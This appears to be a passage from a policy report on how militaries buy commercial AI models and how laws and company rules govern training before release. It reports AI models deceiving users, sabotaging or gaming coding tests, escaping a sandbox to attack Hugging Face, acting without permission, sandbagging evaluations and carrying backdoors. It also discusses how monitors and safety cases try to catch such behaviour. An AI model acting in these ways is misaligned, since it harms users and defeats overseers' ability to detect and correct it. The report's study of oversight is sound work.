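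The ministry can discover that C leaves things out without knowing about A. A tester could give C eight reports, two of which contradict the rest, and see whether the summary mentions those two. The fault's origin matters later, when somebody has to work out which other models share it and how to remove it. If the officer rejects C's summary and nobody tells the company, C may still write training data for its successor.

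People inside the company are in a better position to stop the fault. They decide whether to use A's grades, whether to continue B's training and whether to release C, all before any officer sees a summary. But their evidence may come to them through agents. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose the option that their AI agent had covertly been assigned to favour 86 percent of the time. (They don't say how often people would have chosen it anyway.)

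Refusing would also achieve more at that stage, because the company can discard a model before it influences another. If the company didn't find the fault until it appeared in C, it would have to go back to a version of B from before A graded its answers, and retrain both B and C.

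## How the Pentagon buys and tests commercial AI models

The officer who received the misleading summary could not trace the fault to its source, but the ministry that bought the model might have been able to. Before signing a contract, a buyer can ask how the company trained the model, which other models graded its answers and what went wrong in training, and can walk away if the company won't say. After signing, it has only the rights the contract gives it. Purchase is therefore the armed forces' best opportunity to examine a commercial model's training, but in 2026 the Pentagon has mostly tried to speed purchases up.

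### The January strategy

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. It calls for an "AI-first" force and tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". CNAS points out that the strategy doesn't define alignment. The department's lexicon defines it as a measure of whether models' behavior represents human preferences or values. Under that definition, imperfect alignment could mean anything from a rude answer to a hidden goal, so it is hard to tell which risks Hegseth was accepting.

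The judgment is defensible in general. Nobody can prove that a large model is perfectly aligned, so a force that waited for proof would never field one, and its opponents might not wait. Even CNAS, in a paper about the dangers of misalignment, calls the urgency appropriate. But the strategy sets up measurements mainly for one of the two risks it compares. Officials must report monthly on how fast projects deploy AI and must track how much people use it. The strategy has no similar measure for alignment faults. It requires benchmarks for "model objectivity", but these are aimed at ideological bias.

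Three of its instructions directly affect testing and buying:

- Suppliers must make it possible to deploy their newest models within 30 days of public release, and this is to be a primary criterion in future purchases.
- Officials must eliminate "blockers", a list that includes testing and certification. A board that meets monthly may waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. It is unclear whether this extends to Directive 3000.09, which is department policy and has its own waiver procedure.
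- Every contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, which meant by early July.

The strategy also requires systems built from parts that engineers can replace quickly. This is meant for speed, but it would also help with misalignment, because a unit that can install a new model in a day can replace a faulty one just as quickly.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

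The Pentagon's demand that suppliers allow any lawful use had already led to a disagreement with Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy, the contract terms on how customers may use the model, allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on those two uses.

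In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, gave different reasons for the two exclusions. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these into a picture of anyone's life. He opposed fully autonomous weapons mainly on the grounds that today's models are not reliable enough to run them, though he accepted that such weapons may prove critical for national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

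Hegseth held that the president and his appointees decide how the military fights, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until the afternoon of 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would exclude it as a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

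The Pentagon had a reasonable worry about depending on a company's permission, since a commander under attack should not have to call a software company. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. But Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy, which it had no technical means to enforce.

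Anthropic did not give way, and on 27 February Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. The military kept using Claude for a time. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting, says that Anthropic's models supported American operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

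### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon the same day, for use on classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out some of the contract's wording and claims that the deal has more safeguards than any earlier one, including Anthropic's. OpenAI also said that it opposed the designation of Anthropic. The main terms from both negotiations were:

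| Term | Who asked for it or agreed to it | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | Pentagon | Use |
| No fully autonomous weapons | Anthropic | Use, because of doubts about reliability |
| No mass surveillance of Americans | Anthropic | Use, mainly on principle |
| No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI and the Pentagon | Use |
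| No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans | OpenAI and the Pentagon | Use |
| Rigorous testing before AI goes into autonomous or semi-autonomous systems | OpenAI and the Pentagon | Reliability |
| No models without safety training | OpenAI | Training |
| The model stays in the cloud, and OpenAI runs the filters around it | OpenAI | Operation |

The ban on controlling autonomous weapons applies only where law or policy requires human control. This weakens it, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each engagement. OpenAI relies more on keeping the model in the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the weapon itself. That argument is convincing for a drone that flies out of radio contact, but less convincing for software that assigns targets to a whole fleet from a data centre.

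Only one of these terms concerns training, and it guarantees little. Anthropic's first misaligned model had also been through safety training, and it still sabotaged programming tasks. The wording OpenAI published does not give the Pentagon records of how OpenAI trained its models. The agreement does place OpenAI's engineers, and safety and alignment researchers with security clearances, alongside the government's users. This could be more valuable, because if OpenAI's laboratory finds a fault in a model after the sale, someone who understands the model will be there to warn the users.

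### How far the quarrel was about use

Most of the evidence suggests that the two sides were fighting about how Claude could be used. In his announcement on 27 February, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operations and did not mention any defect in Claude. At the meeting three days earlier, he had praised its "exquisite capabilities". In November, Michael was still saying that the reason for the designation was Anthropic's refusal to allow certain uses. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying that Anthropic does not allow its software to manage battles or develop weapons. His list is longer than the two exclusions the California court described, and he didn't explain the difference.

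Both sides did raise training and reliability. Amodei wrote to Michael in January that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models behave and fail. Michael wrote a four-page memo on 2 March to justify the designation, warning that Claude was a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors and might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data.

The sleeper-agent experiments showed that hidden behaviour is a real danger. But the memo treated it as a danger from one hostile supplier, and in court the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If so, the Pentagon has the same reason to examine the models it buys from other suppliers. Drift is a less serious problem, because a deployed Claude model doesn't change unless Anthropic trains a new model to replace it, and the buyer can test each replacement.

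According to Lin's order, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers already give each new Claude model prompts that imitate real work, then compare its answers with those of people and with baseline results for models. Lin noted that the government's record did not discuss why such tests would miss hidden biases. Research on backdoors offers a reason, since a test prompt without the trigger does not reveal the backdoor, but that reason applies to every supplier's models.

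The Pentagon accepted a deal with OpenAI, which kept more technical control over its system than Anthropic did. This is further evidence that fear of a supplier's interference did not determine the Pentagon's decision. After handing over its models, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, change the models or shut them down. OpenAI's model runs on OpenAI's cloud, and the company runs and updates the filters around it.

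CNAS says the dispute stemmed partly from different views on how to handle reliability and alignment. That fairly describes the arguments, especially Anthropic's. But the Pentagon would have learned nothing more about how Anthropic trained Claude even if either side had won every point.

### Where the dispute stands

The Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic, and courts have ruled differently on the designation under each. On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled that the designation under the first law was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one.

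The appeals court gave more weight to Anthropic's training of Claude than the negotiators had. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing legitimate tasks. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter a deployed model. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, and Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

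The majority also held that Anthropic's motives didn't matter. That could make the second law more useful against misalignment than the first, which concerns sabotage by an adversary, but it is unclear whether the law would cover a fault that nobody intended. The behaviour at issue here was also the easiest kind for a buyer to discover, because Anthropic announced its restrictions, whereas a goal that a model learned by accident won't appear in any company's terms of service.

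On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, there seems to be no public record of a decision.

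Anthropic may have lost the Pentagon as a customer whatever the courts decide. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers, and a government lawyer said the Pentagon meant to finish removing Claude by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*.

### What the fiscal 2026 defence law requires

While the Pentagon and Anthropic argued over contract terms, the department was also supposed to be building a general procedure for judging models. Congress had ordered one in the defence law for fiscal 2026. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, give the deadlines for its two most relevant sections:

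| Deadline | What the Pentagon must do | Section |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | Set up an AI Futures Steering Committee | 1535 |
| 1 June 2026 | Set up a team for assessing AI models | 1533 |
| 31 January 2027 | Send the committee's report to Congress | 1535 |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish a standard framework for assessing models | 1533 |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing major AI systems in use | 1533 |

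Section 1533 comes closest to requiring a review of how a model was trained. Its framework must cover performance, testing, security, compliance with the department's ethical principles and "development documentation". That documentation could include what a supplier rewarded in training and which faults it found, if the team decides to ask for them. Congress gave the team a lot of discretion and set no minimum standards. The team must also write guidelines for models the department is considering buying.

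The compulsory assessments apply only to systems in operational use with at least 500 users a year. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have far fewer users. The hypothetical model that warned a president of a nuclear attack might have a few dozen users.

The timetable is slow by industry standards. The White House memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 120 days to update its buying procedures so it could bring in the most advanced models quickly. That deadline fell on 3 October, eight months before the framework for assessing models is due. If the 30-day rule works as intended, the forces may go through several generations of models in those eight months.

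The section 1535 committee, led by the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has the broader job of proposing policies for evaluating and governing advanced AI, including guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision-making". It has no dedicated staff or budget and has to meet only once a quarter, so it may hold only three or four meetings before its report is due. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed, but the Pentagon doesn't have to announce it, so this isn't strong evidence of a missed deadline. The main products of both sections are still to come.

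Section 6603 covers the intelligence agencies and, as CNAS describes it, requires standards and facilities for testing models before the agencies acquire them, including commercial models for classified networks. Testing at this stage makes sense because agencies can most easily refuse a model before anyone depends on it.

Section 1513 addresses planted faults more directly. It requires a security framework for AI that covers insider threats and data poisoning, and the Pentagon must apply that framework to contractors. The Pentagon must also weigh the framework's benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Given the January strategy, Basumallik and colleagues doubt that it will weigh them evenly without pressure from Congress.

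### What CNAS would add

CNAS wants the government to become a sophisticated customer that doesn't have to take developers' word about their models, starting with its staff. CNAS would treat alignment as a specialism separate from general reliability and add it to the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models for the government. Experts are needed to think of questions such as whether every training image contained a missile launcher, though they don't block any pathway by themselves. The main expense would be salaries, and the government would have to compete with AI companies for scarce staff. CNAS suggests giving outside experts security clearances in advance and keeping them on call.

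More realistic evaluation would help detect models that behave well only in familiar settings. CNAS proposes test environments that simulate military networks, similar to the cyber ranges where people practise attack and defence. Such an environment might have exposed the model that was honest in chat but wrote weak tests in programming tasks. It would be less likely to expose a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in the simulation, or a model that can tell the simulation from a real network. The environments would also be expensive to build and would need updating whenever the real networks changed.

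CNAS pairs this with exercises that assume the model is misaligned. A human team gets the access the model would have, such as to email and code repositories, and looks for ways to do harm without being caught. Because the exercises test the safeguards around the model, they are useful even if the model has hidden its misalignment in every evaluation. They could prevent harm during the military's own trials as well as in the field. However, they require skilled attackers' time, and a human team may miss a method that a model would find.

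The most far-reaching proposal is for training records that outsiders can verify. In a simple version, a developer computes a digital fingerprint of each dataset and each model saved during training, then gives the fingerprints to a third party. If a fault appears later, an auditor can check the developer's data against the fingerprints, so the developer can't secretly substitute cleaner data. With good enough records, investigators could look for rewarded cheating, planted examples, and answers graded by an earlier faulty model. But a matching fingerprint shows only that the data haven't changed since the developer recorded them. Rerunning parts of the training, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest, would show more, but buyers can't rely on that yet.

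CNAS also advises agencies that use AI in sensitive work to consider buying from at least two independent developers, so that one company's mistake doesn't affect every unit and agencies can use one model to check another. If two companies' models each have an independent 5 percent chance of a certain fault, the chance that both have it is 1 in 400. If half of each model's risk instead comes from a shared cause, such as training on the same web data, the chance is about 1 in 40. Agencies would have to pay for a second contract and a second round of integration and testing, and some users might get a slightly worse model. The Pentagon has also reduced its choice of developers by excluding Anthropic.

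Outside evaluators could find problems earliest if companies let them in during development. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring that no test of a finished product would have revealed. CNAS wants agencies to use their purchases to support several evaluators, because developers have conflicts of interest and different evaluators catch different problems. Evaluators need money, security clearances and access to things that companies prefer to keep private.

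A careless buyer could also make matters worse. CNAS warns that if agencies reject any model whose chain of thought has shown an intention to deceive, developers will have an incentive to train away that reasoning without removing the deceptive behaviour. A developer that reports such reasoning may therefore deserve the contract more than one that reports none.

### Secrets, delay and the limits of access

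Companies will object that training methods are their most valuable secrets. Anthropic made this argument when it defended its redactions from METR's review. CNAS hopes for ways to prove claims about training without revealing the data, but it acknowledges that this is harder than verifying records openly. In the meantime, a contract could require only a list of the training environments in which a model was found to cheat and of the models that graded its answers. Testers would learn a lot from this list without the company handing over the data.

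The Pentagon's money alone may not persuade a developer to change how it trains models or keeps records. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, and investors valued the company at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November, according to the CNBC interview that Freedom Bunker quotes. Smaller suppliers that depend on defence work would have less choice about making such changes.

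The effect of delay is easier to estimate. Suppose a supplier releases a better model every four months. If testing and installation take one month, the forces always have a model that is between one and five months old. If they take three months, the model is between three and seven months old. The two extra months of testing could matter in a fast-moving cyber campaign but probably not in a system for assessing collateral damage. Testers could save time by starting before the public release, if the supplier allowed it.

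The hardest problem is verifying a model's alignment, which CNAS says is difficult even with full access to the trained model. A buyer who has all of a model's parameters still can't read its goals from them, and has to infer them from its behaviour and from imperfect tools for examining its internals. Anthropic had full access to its own reward seeker, and standard evaluations still missed the misalignment.

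Training records would help testers decide where to look, but someone still has to interpret them. Anthropic's own reviewers sometimes misread them, and a buyer with less time and less knowledge of the model presumably would too.

A purchasing officer who finds a fault is in a better position than an operator, because refusing the model keeps it away from every unit. But the refusal cannot protect anyone from what the model does inside the company that made it. OpenAI never planned to sell the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so no customer could have refused it.

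## Laws and company rules that apply before a model is released

Customers have no control over a model that its developer never sells, but legislatures can regulate the developer. California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws that apply to some of what happens inside AI companies, and American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. AI companies also set their own rules. OpenAI's newest rules go further than the laws in one respect, by calling for senior staff to approve a training run before it continues.

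### What the laws require

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that this framework must cover developers' own use of their models, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Every three months, developers must also send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

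New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has provisions on internal use that are nearly identical to California's. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an ordinary incident, and large developers must register with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model there. California has no register, but it protects employees who report dangers, which the New York law did not do as of January 2026.

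The European Union's AI Act comes with a code of practice for general-purpose models. Companies that sign the code agree to assess systemic risks, including loss of control, "along the entire model lifecycle". The Act isn't explicit about whether it covers models that only their developers use. Kwon and Casper think it covers most such models, because it applies when a company puts an AI system into service "for own use", and a company that connects a model to its tools and servers has built an AI system. No one has yet tested this reading.

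| Instrument | When the duty begins | Who sees the reports | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Before release or "extensive" internal use | The public sees the framework, and the state sees the summaries | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | The same, plus registration before development | The same, with New York's regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU Act and code | During development, for models that the Act covers | Regulators see a general framework, and a detailed report once a model is on the market | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

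The California figure comes from TensorFeed, the New York figures from the governor's December 2025 announcement, and the European figures from the AI Act. For a company with annual sales of $50 billion, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion, so only the European fine is large enough to matter much to a leading developer.

The White House accord carries no fine. Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI claims that its new programme for outside assessors fulfils its commitments under the accord.

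Military use is partly exempt. The EU's Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out the lawful activity of the federal government. Neither exclusion obviously covers a company training a commercial model for both civilian and military customers. These laws may therefore apply to the training of such a model, which Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover. A version built only for a defence ministry is more likely to be exempt.

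### An internal system that escapes

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws:

- It is unclear which internal systems the laws cover. Neither American state defines "extensive" internal use, and a developer owes the public a report on a particular model only when it gives outsiders access.
- The assessments happen at fixed points, while an internal system can change every day.
- Regulators can't find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what those systems can do. The quarterly summaries don't include the underlying test results, and neither state has an independent way to check them.

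An example adapted from one of theirs, with invented numbers, illustrates the second gap. A company builds a research agent for its own staff and assesses it in January. Its framework requires a new assessment when a single update raises the agent's score on a hacking test by 10 percent or more. Each week the engineers fine-tune the agent on the company's code, and the score rises by 2 percent. After 12 weeks the score is about 27 percent higher than in January (1.02^12 ≈ 1.27), but no single update has triggered a new assessment. In that time the engineers have also let the agent launch other agents and given it access to a shared server, considering each change routine.

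At the end of March the company sends California a summary, which correctly reports that January's assessment found little risk. But that assessment covered a weaker agent with less access. The public learns nothing because no one outside the company uses the agent. If the company calls the project an experiment, it might also argue that its staff don't yet use the agent extensively.

If the company had measured every change against January's score, the limit would have triggered a new assessment in the fifth week, but SB 53 lets the company choose its own criterion. The European code is better here because it lists new tools and more computing power as reasons to update a model's report. However, the provider still judges whether the changes have "materially undermined" its earlier safety argument, and the detailed report is required only for models on the market.

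Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could begin when the company relies on a system's work, or when the system gains access to sensitive infrastructure. These triggers would fit the danger well, but regulators would depend on the company to report when they had been met. A threshold based on the total computing power a model uses would be easier to verify, but it could cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

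### Proposals in Washington

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill shows how hard it is to close the gaps. It would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights from developers, and it provides for tests of scheming and loss of control. But its ban on noncompliant deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. A company could run a powerful model in-house for years without complying, and officials wouldn't know to ask about it unless an employee told them. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on introduction and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first.

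*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes a more ambitious plan, in which federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI and required safeguards at each level, much as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities. Loss of control would be one of the hazards. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. According to the plan, the Pentagon already stations inspectors in its contractors' factories to watch weapons being built, but has no equivalent for AI. Such an examiner might have noticed the research agent's new access in February, without waiting for a summary in March.

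The plan also warns that legal protections for makers of traditional military equipment may shield AI companies when their models fail, even if the companies should have foreseen the fault. If so, a developer could face less liability for a faulty military model than for a faulty civilian one.

### What a safety case must argue

OpenAI wants an examination before training continues. The idea comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where companies have to make a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that argues step by step, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives a similar definition, based on whether a system is acceptably safe to deploy.

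In September 2026, OpenAI proposed an earlier check in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability makes a model behave in ways that are hard to foresee. Developers have no equivalent of the decades of experience with similar wings that an aircraft engineer can rely on.

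The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical part of the guidelines, which amounts to a three-step argument.

The developer has to argue that training won't teach the model to misbehave. People and agents look for loopholes in the training environments, and graders penalise models that exploit them. The team also tracks whether the model recognises when it is being tested, and sets a level of test awareness at which the run must not go ahead. Automated graders are not allowed to see the model's reasoning, because rewarding innocent-looking reasoning could teach the model to hide its plans.

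Teams next argue that the model would stay contained even if it misbehaved. They use versions of the model from earlier in the run to attack its sandbox (the closed environment in which it works) and every service it could access. They also store transcripts so that no person or agent can alter them.

The last step concerns detection. Monitors have to catch known kinds of misbehaviour and alert a person quickly enough to prevent harm.

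An invented calculation shows how the steps fit together. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the model tries to escape during the run, a 5 percent chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 20 percent chance that the monitors miss an escape until it is too late. The risk of a harmful escape is then:

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

This is correct only if the 20 percent miss rate applies to models that have already escaped. A team that tested its monitors on ordinary misbehaviour may be too optimistic, because a model that can defeat a good sandbox is probably also better at avoiding detection. If the monitors would miss such a model 60 percent of the time, the risk is three times as high. The Hugging Face attack is a reason not to treat the layers as independent. OpenAI had a sandbox and alarms, but agents still got out and worked for days before anyone stopped them.

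### Who may stop a run

The guidelines require somebody from another team to look for flaws in the argument, write a dissenting report and estimate the risk independently. This person could challenge the 20 percent figure, and the training team would have to reply. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's Chinese-language account of the guidelines, the case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run. Leaders responsible for a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

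The system automatically pauses a run, even without a veto, if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The company must also be ready to pause every affected run if somebody discovers a problem that invalidates the case, such as a new hole in the network.

Another provision deals with faults that pass from one model to the next. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that developers should be able to trace everything a misaligned model was later used for, such as writing training data or grading answers, so that they can remove its influence. With records of these uses, the company in the earlier example could have identified which of model B's answers model A had graded.

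The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, extends the idea to the rest of a model's development. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it moves to external deployment. During research, OpenAI relies most on sandboxing and monitoring. It relies more on alignment and on controls around the model once employees or customers are using it.

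OpenAI disclosed in November that it has also built what it calls a Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Before this, a research team might have needed its own way to shut down a task. But a person still has to give the order. In the September incident, the run continued for hours after someone began looking at the alert, so a faster switch would have saved little time unless that person had also decided sooner.

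OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before its release because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go ahead without permission, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI still hopes to train later models from the same base.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around regular risk reports and a roadmap for safety work. Semafor reported that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The policy therefore gives staff less reason than OpenAI's guidelines do to stop a training run when competitors are closest.

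### Human judgment at an earlier stage

Pistillo and colleagues report that both companies still leave the major decisions about training and release to people, such as chief scientists, chief executives and members of safety committees. These rules also require human judgment, but about a training run or a release instead of a strike.

The earlier decision has advantages. A research chief can make it before any harm occurs, and has a rule that covers exactly this decision. Refusing also does more good, because rejecting a run prevents everything the model would have done during it, while an officer who rejects a target prevents one strike.

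The evidence available to senior staff may still not reveal misalignment. A reward-seeking model that Anthropic deliberately made misaligned looked normal on standard evaluations, so a chief scientist who saw those results would have had no obvious reason to object. Senior staff also get much of what they read through AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues quote one developer's warning that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

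Approving a training run is also like activating an autonomous weapon. A commander sets an area and a time without seeing each target, and a research chief approves a plan without seeing how the model will behave three weeks later. Both depend on limits that hold without further attention and on someone who is watching and can stop the process. The automatic pause is therefore an important part of the guidelines, because the model being trained is no longer the one the leaders approved.

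In his post on the cancelled model, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants board members and technical staff to have a veto as well as the head of safety, so that the power to stop a run isn't concentrated at one level of management. The engineers who build an environment may notice a fault that never appears in a summary for senior staff. OpenAI's older rules are even weaker. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, internal advisers recommend safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject the recommendation. It is unclear what happens if the head of safety uses the new veto and leadership wants to continue.

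### When companies judge themselves

The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model with "Critical" capabilities, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. That rule was in force in July. After the Hugging Face attack, experts said the models involved might already have reached the threshold at which OpenAI's policy required it to pause their development (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). But OpenAI sets that threshold and decides when a model has reached it, so outsiders could only argue about what the company should have concluded.

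OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for California and Europe, leaves similar room for discretion. It applies to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones. Its benchmarks for severe harm include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far more than anyone has reported from the Hugging Face attack. The framework sorts models into three tiers for loss of control. The second tier is hard to measure because a model in it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. Testers can instruct a model to hide and see whether it succeeds, but a model that deliberately did badly on that test would appear to belong in the first tier. OpenAI acknowledges that most of these tiers are exploratory.

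Companies can also change their rules. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of developers' safety frameworks, compares successive versions with what the companies announced. Anthropic used to reassess its models when their effective computing power had grown fourfold, and now issues a risk report every three to six months. It announced the new schedule but not the removal of the old trigger. Another developer's framework once ruled out releasing a model that reached its "high" risk threshold, but the later version allows release if mitigations reduce the risk.

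Some of these changes may be sensible. A report every few months could catch problems that a computing threshold would miss, such as an agent's access to new tools. But outsiders need to know about a change to judge it. And when a law requires a company to follow its own framework, the company can reduce its legal obligations by weakening that framework.

### Outside assessors

Independent assessors could reduce the need to trust the companies. In November, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would place staff inside the company. Six people from Apollo will spend four months testing whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. To make a safety case, a developer would have to answer these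 questions. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, but may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

Critics say the assessors get much less than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

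Assessors benefit from access to employees, who can tell them where to look. At OpenAI in June, some staff knew that agents were posting messages on a shared server, but the leaders of incident response did not. An assessor who had only the official documents might also have missed this.

### Competition and the cost of caution

A company that pauses alone may lose ground to one that doesn't. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows for this with a clause, quoted by AiNews, that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, but one careless company could still give the others a reason to lower their standards.

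Shared rules would weaken that incentive. At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the proposal. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't specify where the threshold should be or how a company would pass the check.

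Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's stricter security after July required substantial engineering work and significantly delayed research. Monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Many projects had to wait until engineers moved them to a safer environment. These projects presumably included some safety research, since OpenAI said it was moving that work first.

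These demands weigh most heavily on small experiments. A company can spend weeks reviewing a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but a researcher who wants to try 20 ideas in a week cannot write a safety case for each. Kwon and Casper also warn that a rule broad enough to catch every risky internal system would burden legitimate research. A developer could reduce the burden by doing most of the analysis once, before the largest run, and letting smaller experiments proceed within the limits that analysis justified.

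### Monitoring after release

Some developers argue that much of this effort should go into watching models in use, because real work reveals faults that tests don't. OpenAI has good evidence for part of this claim. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained for long tasks and given to a limited number of its staff. The model failed in ways that no existing evaluation had captured. OpenAI withdrew it, built new tests from the failures, improved the monitoring and then restored limited access.

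A safety case written before that trial would have relied on the evaluations that missed the problem. Tests before release may never be much use for some risks. For harmful manipulation, such as influence campaigns, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* favors monitoring after release, because the risk depends on how people use a model and how others react.

But the staff in OpenAI's trial were using an unreleased model under close watch, so the trial mainly supports a gradual start inside the company. Monitoring can also detect harm during training. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July attack with its new system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Monitoring that started only at release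 would have missed this.

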